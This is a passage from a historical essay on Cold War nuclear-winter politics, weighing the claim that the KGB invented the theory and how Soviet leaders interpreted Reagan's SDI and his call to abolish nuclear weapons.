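Sagan had also recommended reducing national stockpiles to a total of 100 megatons or less. Goure noted that Soviet scientists had not publicly endorsed this limit, even though they were telling foreigners that a 100-megaton war would end human life. If the Soviet government believed its own warning, it had good reason to at least discuss Sagan's figure. Instead, Soviet broadcasters used nuclear winter to argue against SDI. In February 1986, Radio Moscow said in an English broadcast that some warheads would always get past a missile defence and could still cause a nuclear winter. Both governments had interpreted the hypothesis to support their existing weapons policies.

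In January 1985 Jeremiah Gertler of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, offered a less complacent response. He argued that nuclear winter had consequences for policy even if nobody could prove it. According to Burr, his suggestions included avoiding cities that would burn easily and giving the president an estimate of each planned strike's "boomerang effect" on the United States. Gertler also warned that if only one superpower believed in nuclear winter, the other might be less restrained. By that argument, Washington should have wanted Soviet leaders to believe the warning, however their propagandists used it.

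Senator William Cohen, who had asked for the review, said the Pentagon could hardly have made a proper evaluation in 17 pages. George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, called the report "mostly mush".

### Weak research, propaganda and the truth of the hypothesis

The judgment that the Soviet research was weak is well supported. The CIA's analysts, Goure, Weinberger and some Soviet scientists all criticised it. But the analysts acknowledged in a footnote that a few Western scientists thought the research was original and useful.

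There is also strong evidence, including Ponomarev's speech and the silence about Stenchikov's correction, that Moscow used the research as propaganda. As with the peace campaigns, this evidence does not establish whether Soviet leaders were afraid. Weinberger went too far when he wrote that the Soviets showed no evidence of regarding nuclear winter as "anything more than an opportunity for propaganda". Three months earlier, the intelligence agencies had told the government that they did not know how seriously the Soviet leadership took it. Weinberger conceded at the end of his report that any serious Soviet views were "hidden from us".

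None of this was evidence that the hypothesis was false. The CIA's analysts and Goure expressly declined to judge its scientific validity. If an official had become more worried because Soviet scientists seemed to have confirmed TTAPS, learning that the confirmation was not independent was a reason to return to the earlier estimate of the risk, but not to go below it, because the American studies did not depend on Aleksandrov's model. The CIA's analysts also noted that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the cold might still cause significant crop damage in some areas.

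Few officials wrote explicitly that nuclear winter was false because the Russians were promoting it, but they mixed their judgments of the theory's politics and its science in subtler ways. Burr reports that some people in the administration saw the theory as a political attempt to advance arms control. That may have been why some scientists publicised it, but their motives had no bearing on how much soot a burning city would produce. Weinberger also gave Soviet propaganda its own section in a report on the climate. He was entitled to include it because Congress had asked how the Soviet Union was using the research, but readers could easily have concluded that the propaganda counted against the science.

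### The research that governments did not do

The obvious way to reduce the uncertainty was to study the fires. Weinberger agreed that the government needed more research, and an interagency committee discussed spending $50 million over five years. The resulting programme added only $2 million for 1986 to the $3.5 million already planned. American officials had good reason to complain that the Soviet government would not approve fire experiments, but their own government also showed little urgency about resolving the question.

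Later official reviewers were more worried than Weinberger had been. In March 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called nuclear winter a plausible theory with numerous uncertainties. The White House science office objected that the auditors were giving the theory more validity than it deserved and asked them to change the report's tone, but they refused. In 1988 a group of government and university experts studied the effects of the cold on crops for a federal committee, at the Agriculture Department's request. They found a high chance of complete crop failure as far south as 36°N, roughly the latitude of Tennessee, if temperatures fell by 15°C for even one month of the growing season. They also thought that an earlier international study might have grossly underestimated the harm to people. The White House apparently did nothing to publicise their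 findings.

Civil defence officials had the most practical reason to study nuclear winter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* (September 1985), a study for the Pentagon had raised doubts about whether civil defence plans would work in a nuclear winter. A spokesman for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was responsible for those plans, said the agency "has not gone into the long-range implications".

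The Guardian reported on 30 December 2014 that Britain's Home Office, which was responsible for civil defence, decided in 1984 not to assess the theory. The department therefore had no basis for calling it true or false. The decision also spared officials an awkward answer about whether their existing preparations were adequate. Since 1983 the government had required local councils to prepare civil defence plans, and it advised households to store enough food for 14 days. Those preparations would have been badly inadequate if the harvest failed for a year.

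The Home Office made this decision the same year Thatcher pressed for an urgent meeting on Soviet fears of a surprise attack. She could act on those fears at little expense, but preparing Britain for a nuclear winter would have required the government to store food for more than 50 million people or admit that it could not protect them.

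## The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter

In the 1980s American officials accused Moscow of exploiting nuclear winter. The claim that the KGB invented it came later, from Sergei Tretyakov, who headed political intelligence for Russia's foreign intelligence service in New York from 1995 until he defected in 2000. He told the American journalist Pete Earley, who published the claim in *Comrade J* (2008), a book about Tretyakov's career. The FBI and Estonia's foreign intelligence service have since repeated it as fact.

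### What Tretyakov said

According to Tretyakov, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, wanted to stop NATO's Pershing II missiles and ordered the Soviet Academy of Sciences to produce a doomsday report that would bring more West Germans out to demonstrate. One ingredient was a study by Kirill Kondratyev of how dust storms cooled the Karakum desert in Soviet Central Asia. A Soviet news service publicised the study. The other ingredient was a paper by Golitsyn, Moiseev and Aleksandrov, who supposedly used a mathematical model to estimate how much dirt and debris a nuclear attack on Germany would throw into the atmosphere.

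According to the book, the KGB kept this second paper out of scientific journals because Western specialists would have found it ridiculous. Its officers passed the findings to contacts in peace and environmental groups. They also "targeted" *Ambio*, the Swedish journal that published Paul Crutzen and John Birks's article on smoke in June 1982. Tretyakov did not date the operation, but it would have to fall between about 1979, when NATO decided to deploy the missiles, and 1982.

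Tretyakov took no part in the alleged KGB campaign. He heard about it from a former KGB officer and looked into it at the Red Banner Institute, the KGB's school for spies. In a 2018 column in The Times, the British science writer Matt Ridley quotes him as saying that the KGB was especially proud that "it created the myth of nuclear winter". Tretyakov also said he "was told" that Soviet scientists knew the theory was "completely ridiculous". He had not identified any documents as evidence when he died in 2010.

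People who repeat this story often confuse three claims that need different evidence. If the KGB invented nuclear winter, there should be a Soviet version older than the Western ones. If it fed the idea to Western scientists, something in their papers should have come from Moscow. If it only promoted someone else's idea, we should expect to find only Soviet publicity after the Western work appeared, and there was plenty of that from 1983 onwards.

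### Kondratyev's desert

Kondratyev's desert research was real, but it was old and openly published. It was part of CAENEX, a Soviet programme that measured how the atmosphere absorbs and scatters sunlight. On 25 October 1970 an Il-18 laboratory aircraft descended rapidly at noon to measure sunlight at different heights. *Vertical profiles of the quantitative characteristics of the field* (1974) gives the results. Kondratyev, Vasil'ev and Grishechkin (1973) had already published *Vertical profiles of short-wave radiation characteristics in the free atmosphere* in the Soviet Academy's journal, and Kondratyev described the programme for foreign readers in the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin.

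In 1976 Colorado State University published Kondratyev's *Comparison between the measured and calculated spectral characteristics of shortwave radiation*, a report on the 1970 measurements over the desert. The series it belonged to also appeared in the transactions of a Leningrad observatory. All of this was at least three years before NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy the missiles, so the KGB can't have ordered the research as a way to stop them.

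Ridley, following Rupert Darwall's book *Green Tyranny*, avoids the problem by saying that the Academy applied "some older work" of Kondratyev's to a nuclear war in Germany. That is possible, but it would mean that the desert study was ordinary science and that only the second paper was invented, and nobody has produced a copy of that paper. Kondratyev was also an unlikely accomplice, since he later became one of Aleksandrov's sharpest critics.

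Western scientists did not need the Soviets to suggest that nuclear war might affect the climate either. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a mid-1970s American government booklet available on Atomic Archive, cited the National Academy of Sciences for the possibility that a nuclear war would lower temperatures and harm agriculture.

### How Crutzen and Birks came to write about smoke

Crutzen already had ties to *Ambio*, so the journal did not need the KGB to find him. According to Fahy (2024), in *Paul Crutzen and the politics of the environment*, Crutzen joined its editorial board in October 1972 and that year wrote an article for it warning that exhaust from supersonic airliners could destroy the ozone layer. When the journal planned an issue on the aftermath of nuclear war, it asked him to write about ozone again. He brought in Birks, who had studied how past nuclear tests affected ozone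 and was spending a sabbatical at Crutzen's institute in Mainz.

Crutzen and Birks were studying ozone loss before they turned to smoke. The heat of a nuclear fireball turns nitrogen and oxygen in the air into nitric oxide, which destroys ozone in the stratosphere. To their surprise, Crutzen's model showed no ozone loss. *Ambio*'s war scenario used modern warheads, and the fireballs of weapons below about a megaton do not reach the stratosphere. Lower down, nitrogen oxides help create ozone, so Crutzen and Birks began to wonder whether a war would cause a poisonous smog instead.

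Fires would add more of the ingredients for smog, so they used published figures on forest fires to calculate what a million square kilometres of burning forest would release. Crutzen already knew this subject well, because he had organised research flights over burning vegetation in Brazil in the late 1970s. But smog also needs sunlight, and they found that the smoke might block as much as 99 per cent of it.

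A planted Soviet report would have added nothing to this calculation, because Tretyakov's report was about dirt and debris and Crutzen and Birks were writing about smoke. They did not cite Kondratyev, Aleksandrov or Moiseev, and neither Earley nor anyone else has pointed to a number in their article that came from Moscow. Earley himself wrote that there was no reason to suspect Crutzen, Birks or the journal knew of any KGB scheme.

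The article also doesn't contain the idea that the KGB is supposed to have planted, that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the ground. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock et al., 2023) points out that Crutzen and Birks did not say whether the smoke would cool or warm it. Ridley is therefore wrong to say they predicted "bitter cold". The TTAPS scientists calculated the cooling, and they had begun their work before the *Ambio* article appeared. According to the CIA, they decided in 1981 to apply what they knew about dust to nuclear war, and added smoke after Crutzen and Birks showed that it mattered.

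The journal did have Soviet contacts. Fahy lists Joseph Rotblat among the advisers who planned the issue and chose its authors. Rotblat had helped found the Pugwash conferences, which Soviet scientists attended under Party supervision. Yevgeny Chazov, Brezhnev's doctor, wrote an article for the issue with a Soviet psychiatrist, but it was about human behaviour. The introduction openly expressed the hope that a realistic assessment of nuclear war might help to deter one. So the issue had a political purpose and Moscow had a possible way to influence it, but Rotblat's Soviet acquaintances are very weak evidence that a Soviet forgery reached Crutzen's computer.

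Ridley also finds it significant that the article appeared in the month when protests against the missiles peaked. The timing is probably not a coincidence, but a simpler explanation than KGB involvement is that the new missiles in eastern and western Europe had alarmed both the demonstrators and the Swedish academy that published *Ambio*.

### When Soviet research began

In December 1984, while many of the scientists involved were still travelling and talking, the CIA and its partner agencies concluded that Soviet research on nuclear winter "began in 1983" and came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". The analysts also accused the Soviet scientists of intellectual dishonesty and described a large propaganda campaign, so they would have had good reason to report any signs that Moscow had invented the hypothesis.

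They could still have missed a secret KGB report, since most of their information came from scientists and diplomats. But such a report is hard to reconcile with what the Soviet scientists did in 1983. If Aleksandrov had already helped model the effects of an attack on Germany for Andropov, he had no obvious need to base his first public study on the TTAPS worst case, and he would not have confused dust with smoke in a way that other scientists could easily criticise.

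Tsygichko's claim that the General Staff had studied the climate in the early 1970s would not support Tretyakov's account even if it were true. Tsygichko says the analysts believed their alarming result and the leadership ignored it, while Tretyakov says the KGB spread abroad a result that the scientists who produced it did not believe.

Tretyakov also said that nobody in Moscow had ever believed in nuclear winter. That is too strong, since General Danilevich recalled that many officers did.

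### What can be said for Tretyakov

Tretyakov was a senior intelligence officer. The Daily Beast's *Revealed*, an article about how the KGB recruited spies, names him beside Oleg Gordievsky as one of the defectors who supplied most of what the West knows about the other side's Cold War operations. The operation he described was consistent with the KGB's other work, which included forging documents and campaigning hard against the same missiles. Kondratyev had worked in the desert, the other scientists Tretyakov named did study nuclear winter, and *Ambio* did publish the article that drew attention to smoke. The KGB's central archives are still closed, so nobody can rule out that they contain an order from Andropov.

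He is more reliable on events he was close to. In New York he handled Russian intelligence reports himself, but he knew the nuclear winter story only from a colleague and from what he read at a spy school. The colleague and the school both had an interest in making the KGB look clever. Ridley, who is sympathetic to the account, concedes that the colleagues "may have been exaggerating their role". Gordievsky, by comparison, had worked on the programme he reported on, and he brought documents with him.

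The correct details add little support either, since anyone could have read about the Soviet scientists and the *Ambio* article in published sources by the time Earley was writing. Some of the details may come from different projects. Golitsyn also worked on desert dust, and the reading list in *CADEX Science*, from the German lower-atmosphere research institute TROPOS, includes a 1993 article by him and an American colleague, D. A. Gillette, on a joint Soviet-American experiment about Asian dust and its effects on weather and climate. Someone retelling the story years later could easily have combined desert dust, Soviet climate models and the campaign against the missiles into one operation.

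The closed archives are the best reason to keep an open mind. They could contain an order to write a frightening report, or a boast from a KGB station that it had passed one to a peace group. Either would show that the KGB tried to spread such an idea before 1983. The archives leave less room for the claim that Western scientists got the idea from the KGB, because anyone can check the reasoning of Crutzen and Birks and the TTAPS scientists in the published papers, and so far nobody has found a step that depends on Soviet data. Western scientists seem to have reached the idea independently, even if the KGB also invented a version of it.

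The KGB therefore almost certainly did not invent the scientific theory of nuclear winter. The only evidence that it fed the idea to Western scientists is Tretyakov's word. Only Soviet promotion of the theory is well documented.

### How the story spread

In April 2011 an FBI unit that works with universities repeated Tretyakov's account in *Higher Education and National Security*, a paper meant to warn them about foreign spies. The paper uses the story as an example of how foreign services spread false information. It quotes Earley's description of the desert experiments and the mathematical model as if they belonged to one report, and adds that the KGB "had the report published in a Swedish journal".

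Earley had written the opposite, that the KGB avoided scientific journals. The FBI named no other source for the addition. It may have seen *Ambio* in the same chapter and assumed that the Soviet report and the article by Crutzen and Birks were the same. The mistake made the story more damaging because it attributed a refereed article by two Western chemists to the KGB. The paper gives no sign that the FBI checked the claim in its own files, though readers could reasonably have supposed that it had.

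Darwall then retold the story in *Green Tyranny*, calling the people who spread the theory "dupes in a disinformation exercise scripted by the KGB", and Ridley drew on the book to repeat the story in The Times. Ridley was more careful than Darwall, writing that nobody could be entirely certain of the KGB's role but that it had undoubtedly amplified the alarm. But he presented nuclear winter as a theory dead since 1986, although Robock, Stenchikov and others had revived the research in 2007.

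### The Estonian report of 2025

The story reappeared in February 2025 in the annual report of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. In a chapter called *The Kremlin's pipe dream*, the service also warned that Russia planned to revive the fear of nuclear winter that year, especially among Americans, to discourage military aid to Ukraine. It expected the campaign to use television, YouTube, podcasts and, if possible, well-known American science communicators. One of its promoters was Vladimir Pozner, a 90-year-old television presenter who had offered to bring back the televised Soviet-American dialogues of the 1980s.

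The service based its account of the plan itself on its own secret information, writing that "according to our information" the Kremlin had meant to wait for the result of the American presidential election. Outsiders cannot check that, but an intelligence service has good reason to protect a source inside a current Russian operation, and watching Russia is this service's main job. It also gave enough detail about people, media and timing for others to see whether the prediction came true. Mathias Hammer (2025), in *Russia to target Americans with 'nuclear winter' propaganda, Estonia intelligence says*, adds a plausible motive. Officials and experts in Moscow had spent months debating why Russia's nuclear threats were not having the desired effect.

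The service's history is much weaker. In it, the service wrote that "it has since been revealed" that a KGB disinformation campaign had started the debate, but did not say who had revealed it or when. The service cannot have been protecting a source, because the only known source, Tretyakov, had told his story in a published book. It also wrote that Moscow had "enlisted" prominent Western scientists who were probably unaware of the theory's KGB origins, but it named none of them and described no approach to any of them.

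The chapter includes a picture of hundreds of thousands of people demonstrating against the Pershing II. According to its caption, nuclear winter created "fertile ground" for the protests. The dates make this very unlikely. West Germans held huge demonstrations against the missiles in October 1981, June 1982 and October 1983. Sagan's article in *Parade*, which brought nuclear winter to a mass audience, appeared after all of them, on 30 October 1983, and the first missiles arrived the following month.

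When Hammer reported the Estonian warning for the news site Semafor, he cited the declassified CIA study and wrote only that the KGB had tried to use the threat of nuclear winter to persuade the West to reduce its arsenals. He did not repeat the claim that the KGB invented the theory. His version of the history supports the Estonian warning just as well, and may support it better, because a reader who believes the KGB invented nuclear winter could easily mistake any American scientist who discusses it on a podcast for a Russian recruit.

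## How Soviet leaders read Reagan's call to abolish nuclear weapons

In the 1980s Soviet leaders also had to decide whether a rival's fear of nuclear war was real. Reagan said repeatedly that he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, yet his government was building new ones and had begun research on defenses against Soviet missiles. They could read his speeches but not his diary or the minutes of his meetings, so they had much weaker evidence of what he believed than historians have today.

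### The evidence that Reagan meant it

In November 1983, Reagan told the Japanese parliament that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. He gave up nothing by saying so, so the private record is better evidence of whether he meant it. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, quotes minutes of a secret meeting with his senior national security advisers in December 1984 that give his goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The article's author had doubted Paul Lettow's book *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons*, but came to agree with it after 20 years of work in the records.

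In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In a letter to an old friend, described in The Moscow Times' *Reagan's Lost Letter to Brezhnev*, he also denied news reports that he was pursuing missile defence only as a bargaining chip. If this denial were false, he would have had much less reason to make it to a friend than in public.

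Reagan also went further than his advisers wanted. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, Reagan welcomed the plan, although the director of the American arms control agency called it "largely propaganda" (National Security Archive, 2016). The two leaders met at Reykjavik that October. Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser, recalled that over lunch on the last day Reagan wanted to be sure he had made clear to Gorbachev that the United States would give up ballistic missiles but not all nuclear weapons. A few hours later, Reagan told Gorbachev that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him.

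Reagan was almost certainly sincere about wanting to abolish nuclear weapons, but he also wanted a missile defence. When he had to choose between them at Reykjavik, he chose missile defence.

### Why a shield looked like preparation for a first strike

On 23 March 1983 Reagan proposed research on ways to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. This research became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited such defences. Under the treaty each side stayed open to retaliation, so neither could expect to gain by attacking.

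A shield far too weak to stop a full attack could still have upset this balance. In 1986 American officials thought the Soviet Union had about 9,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. Suppose an American first strike would destroy 90 per cent of them on the ground, and a shield could shoot down up to 800 of the rest. The table shows what would happen before and after the 50 per cent cut that both governments said they wanted.

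| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Warheads that get past the shield if Moscow attacks first | 8,200 | 3,700 |
| Warheads that survive an American first strike | 900 | 450 |
| Warheads that get past the shield in retaliation | 100 | 0 |

The shield barely helps the United States if Moscow attacks first. If Washington attacks first, the shield reduces the retaliation from 900 warheads to 100, and after the cut it stops all of it. Soviet leaders therefore had good reason to refuse deep cuts unless defences were also limited. They could also have built more missiles, but only one in ten of the new warheads would have survived the first strike.

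These assumptions favour the attacker. Soviet missile crews could fire within minutes of a warning, before most American warheads arrived, and some Soviet submarines were always at sea. After the cut, the Americans would also have had fewer warheads to attack with. Even in the left-hand column, 100 warheads could destroy 100 cities, and no sane president would have taken that risk. But Soviet planners would have had to trust the president's sanity and their own warning system, which had falsely reported an attack in September 1983.

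American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes a 1983 intelligence estimate that Moscow would see "considerable value" in using its defences against a weakened American retaliation. He argues that Soviet leaders applied this logic to Reagan's plan and could only conclude that it was meant to weaken their deterrent. They also considered SDI together with the new Pershing II missiles in Europe and more accurate American long-range missiles, both of which would have been useful in a first strike.

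The first-strike argument also helps to explain why Moscow was so worried about a system it had ridiculed as ineffective, which puzzled Americans at the time. The Los Angeles Times put the question to experts after Reykjavik in *‘Star Wars’ Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority*. In GBH's *Interview with Gennady Gerasimov* (1987), the Soviet Foreign Ministry's spokesman called SDI both "a silly idea" and "dangerous". Both descriptions fit a shield with the capacity in the table, which could not have stopped a full Soviet attack but could have stopped retaliation by the missiles left after an American first strike.

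### Andropov's answer and the scientists' assessment

Andropov replied within days, telling *Pravda* that the United States wanted missile defence so that it could strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Arthur Hartman, the American ambassador, summarised the interview in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* (1983). He thought its tone was the sharpest a top Soviet leader had taken for some time. He attributed this partly to concern about the new defence policy, but also to irritation over an earlier Reagan speech and defensiveness about Soviet missiles in Europe.

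Andropov was applying an existing theory about missile defence to Reagan's speech. The theory was reasonable, but he had no evidence that Reagan wanted a first strike. He could not have been responding to a careful study of SDI, because the programme did not formally exist until 1984. Podvig found in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior official who dealt with the defence industry, that neither the leadership nor the military appreciated the scale of the American plans in 1983.

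Yevgeny Velikhov, who was also promoting Soviet research on nuclear winter, chaired a secret commission on missile-defence technology for the defence industry. It concluded that prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. He also worked on public reports about SDI with Roald Sagdeev, director of the Space Research Institute, and other members of the Committee of Soviet Scientists. Podvig thinks the two groups almost certainly reached very similar conclusions. If so, Soviet scientists were more candid in public about missile defence than about nuclear winter, perhaps because this time an honest assessment suited the government well enough.

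Vladislav Zubok describes the scientists as less decisive in the Boston Review. He had not seen the secret commission's recommendations, but inferred from two Soviet officials' recollections that it had "waffled". Kataev's papers are better evidence of the commission's technical findings. Its advice may still have sounded equivocal to politicians, because internal reports also recommended more Soviet research on beam weapons.

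The weapons industry took advantage of that advice. According to Zubok, some designers thought SDI was a bluff but still asked for money to develop new technology. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defence and another that included anti-satellite weapons and studies of weapons that could hit the Earth from space. Many of the projects were older than SDI, and the government did not commit to deploying any of them.

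Four months later, in Geneva, Gorbachev told Reagan that Soviet space research was peaceful and that only the Americans had military aims. This was false, but the Soviet research may have made his suspicion more sincere, since his engineers were studying the kind of weapon he accused the Americans of planning.

### Gorbachev's doubts at Geneva

When Gorbachev took office in March 1985, he asked his adviser Alexander Yakovlev for an assessment of Reagan. Svetlana Savranskaya and Tom Blanton, who published it in the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), note its non-ideological tone. Yakovlev found Reagan's positions far from clear-cut and saw some chance of better relations. In April Reagan wrote to Gorbachev that he was struck by the suggestion that SDI was meant for an attack, and that he saw the programme as a way to abolish nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied in June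 that defences in space could carry out "purely offensive missions".

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva on 19 and 20 November 1985. At the second plenary session, according to the State Department's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meeting* (1985), Gorbachev said that any shield could be pierced, so SDI made sense only against a retaliatory strike. He also warned that computers would have to make the decisions while political leaders sat in bunkers. The next day he said the Americans might believe they could obtain a first-strike capability, and that the Soviet Union had to plan for the worst case.

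Gorbachev also had a financial explanation for Reagan's commitment to SDI. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) for 20 November, he said he had asked a Soviet scientist about it, and she had told him that SDI would bring between $600 billion and a trillion dollars in military spending. Reagan called this a fantasy. Soviet designers were themselves using SDI to raise money, so the explanation applied rather well to the Soviet Union.

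Gorbachev could not settle on one reading of SDI. Zubok writes that he wondered whether it was a fantasy, a way to extract concessions, or an attempt to lull Moscow while preparing a first strike. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that he left Geneva understanding that SDI came from Reagan's personal conviction and hatred of nuclear war. He told Reagan that he could understand "on a human level" how the idea had captured Reagan's imagination, and called the arguments part of "one man's dream". But Reagan would leave office in three years, so his conviction was not much of a guarantee.

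Reagan was no more willing to rely on Gorbachev's word. Gorbachev asked him several times why he would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that no individual could ask the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. This was reasonable, but Gorbachev could also have said that he could not ask the Soviet people to rely on his personal faith in Reagan's word about SDI.

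### The offer to share the technology

Reagan answered the first-strike argument by promising that the United States would share a working defence with everyone, including the Soviet Union. If both sides had the same defence, neither could use it to attack safely. He compared the defence to the gas masks that armies kept after countries agreed not to use poison gas. The promise was essential to his case, because without it Moscow would have to disarm while a rival acquired a defence.

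Gorbachev pointed out that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. At Reykjavik, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 11 October 1986, he said he could not take Reagan's offer to share the Strategic Defense Initiative seriously when the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even "milk factories". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

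Soviet leaders also had a military reason to doubt the offer. A rival that received the whole system would learn how to defeat it, so American generals would have had strong grounds to resist handing it over, and Reagan might have been unable to keep the promise even if he was sincere.

At Geneva, Georgy Korniyenko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, asked whether a president 10 or 15 years later would follow Reagan's reasoning, since by then the weapons would exist and governments had thrown treaties away before. McFarlane conceded that no administration could bind its successors, and could only point out that the United States had kept observing an arms agreement after its scheduled expiry. At about the same time, Reagan made much the same point in a private talk with Gorbachev by a fireplace. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) records that Gorbachev cited the Soviet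 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and Reagan remarked that the two of them might not always be there. In 2002 a later president withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty.

Jack Matlock, Reagan's Soviet specialist, thought Gorbachev made a "strategic error" by not demanding Reagan's promise to share missile defenses in writing. This is a good criticism, because Gorbachev would have learned something if Washington had refused to put the promise in a treaty, and could have used the refusal to embarrass Reagan, while American officials would have had to work out what sharing meant if Washington had agreed. Reagan did offer such a treaty at Reykjavik, tied to the elimination of ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev didn't ask for its terms.

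Reagan also offered to let Soviet scientists visit American laboratories to check that SDI was defensive. Gorbachev would accept open laboratories only to verify a ban on space weapons. Like Khrushchev, he did not want inspection without disarmament. His objection was partly sound, because a visitor who saw a powerful laser could not have known what a future government would aim it at.

### The collapse at Reykjavik

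At Reykjavik on 11 October, Gorbachev played down his fear of SDI, saying that it was not a military concern at present and that the Soviet Union would find a different way to respond. He said his difficulty was persuading his people and allies to disarm while Washington was destroying the ABM Treaty. The next day he told Reagan that SDI tests would lead to a system able to destroy the Soviet nuclear force. He may have been thinking of different periods, but he also had bargaining reasons for both statements. He did not want to look weak on the first day, and he needed to justify his refusal on the second.

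By the afternoon of 12 October, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to halve their strategic weapons in the first five. The American text would then have eliminated the remaining ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, while the Soviet text would have eliminated all strategic weapons, including bombers. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) shows the two leaders resolving this difference in a few sentences. Reagan said it would be fine to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it."

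But Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research and testing to laboratories for the ten years. Reagan wanted to allow whatever testing the treaty permitted, and his administration had recently adopted a broader reading of it under which the US could build and test prototypes. Reagan asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev said that if he did, people in Moscow would call him a *durak*, a fool. They left without an agreement.

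In theory, Reagan had a good answer to the first-strike argument. Neither side could deploy a defence until the missiles were gone, and by then there would be no retaliation to block. The danger to Moscow was in the years before that. If the United States had tested a shield in space by the early 1990s and then broken the agreement, it would have faced the smaller Soviet force in the right-hand column of the table. Hidden missiles were also a danger, because if each side had secretly kept 100 and only the United States had a shield, only the American missiles would have been a threat.

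Still, Velikhov's commission estimated that beam weapons would not reach even the prototype stage until about four years after the ten-year limit ended. If that was right, whether SDI was tested outdoors or kept in the laboratory for those ten years would have made little difference to its progress or to the danger it posed. Gerold Yonas (2016), SDI's first chief scientist, wrote that the failure had haunted him for decades. He blamed Gorbachev's fear of a space race and Reagan's "misguided commitment to SDI".

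Each side took the other's refusal as a sign of bad faith. Rowny says that he and other advisers had persuaded Reagan at lunch that Gorbachev was "simply trying to kill" SDI. Reagan wrote in his diary, as quoted by Christopher Klein, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." In Moscow, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan could not control "his gang" and appeared to be a liar. Reagan's refusal was evidence that he would not accept abolition on Soviet terms, but not good evidence that he wanted a first strike, because a president planning one would hardly have offered to eliminate the missiles he needed for it.

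### How much SDI worried Moscow

Savranskaya and Blanton treat Gorbachev's concern as genuine and believe he mainly feared nuclear weapons in space. Peter Westwick, in Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, also takes seriously the fear that SDI was offensive, and complains that earlier writers relied almost entirely on American sources. Gorbachev's interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, recalled a worry in Moscow that space lasers might strike targets on Earth. But he also heard Velikhov say at Reykjavik that this would be extremely difficult and not worth the cost. Gorbachev therefore had access to advice that weakened the fear of space lasers, even if he kept using the argument.

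Zubok thinks SDI continued to trouble Gorbachev throughout 1986 but did not cause panic. In March Gorbachev suggested to the Politburo that they "just stop being afraid of the SDI", because the Americans were counting on that fear to exhaust the Soviet Union. Before Reykjavik he warned his colleagues that the country would lose a new arms race. He worried about the economy at least as much as about a surprise attack, and the warning also helped him argue for reform.

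Podvig gives SDI the smallest role. He argues that Moscow saw it as an obstacle to arms reductions, and that Soviet negotiators would have offered more on other weapons if stopping SDI had been their main aim. His argument fits the talks of 1984 and 1985 better than Reykjavik, where Gorbachev made large concessions on missiles but withdrew them when Reagan would not limit SDI.

American officials had a motive to overestimate Soviet fear of SDI, because the more frightened Moscow was, the more credit the program deserved for bringing it to negotiate. Shultz later wrote, in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that the Soviets were "genuinely alarmed". Two days after Reykjavik, White House staff drafted talking points, printed in another State Department *Editorial Note*, that called SDI the "necessary lever" for getting Moscow to discuss deep reductions. That argument also gave Soviet readers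 a reason to doubt that SDI was only meant to protect people.

Gorbachev also used the issue. In a televised address two days after the summit, he called SDI "the symbol of obstruction to the cause of peace", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sees Gains for Geneva Talks*. He told the Politburo that they should actively continue "our peace offensive", a term Moscow's Western critics also used. His fear of SDI was probably real, though it varied from month to month and he exaggerated it when useful.

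On 14 October 1986 the Politburo also asked for faster work on countermeasures to SDI. By July 1987 the military and the weapons industry had plans for decoys, missiles that burned out sooner, and large missiles that would split into several targets early in flight. Most of these relied on proven technology and were relatively cheap. Podvig argues that the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue reductions, and later in 1987 they effectively dropped their demand for limits on SDI. Gorbachev no longer had to know whether Reagan's promise to share SDI was sincere, because Soviet missiles could get through even if Reagan or a successor broke that promise.

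## Gorbachev's disarmament plan and the acceptance of inspection, 1985–1987

On 15 January 1986, nine months before Reykjavik, Gorbachev published a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000, which the State Department summarises in another *Editorial Note*. The United States and the Soviet Union would begin by halving the weapons that could reach each other's territory, to no more than 6,000 warheads each. From 1990 Britain, France and China would join them, and all five countries would give up their short-range nuclear weapons. From 1995 they would destroy whatever remained, and inspectors would verify this on site.

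The two superpowers would also scrap their medium-range missiles in Europe at an early stage and ban weapons in space, which would have ended SDI. Unlike Khrushchev in 1959, Gorbachev did not propose to abolish armies, so the Soviet Union would have kept its advantage in ground forces in Europe. Von Hippel (2026) notes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that the Soviet embassy in Washington published the plan as a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*.

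### A plan from the General Staff

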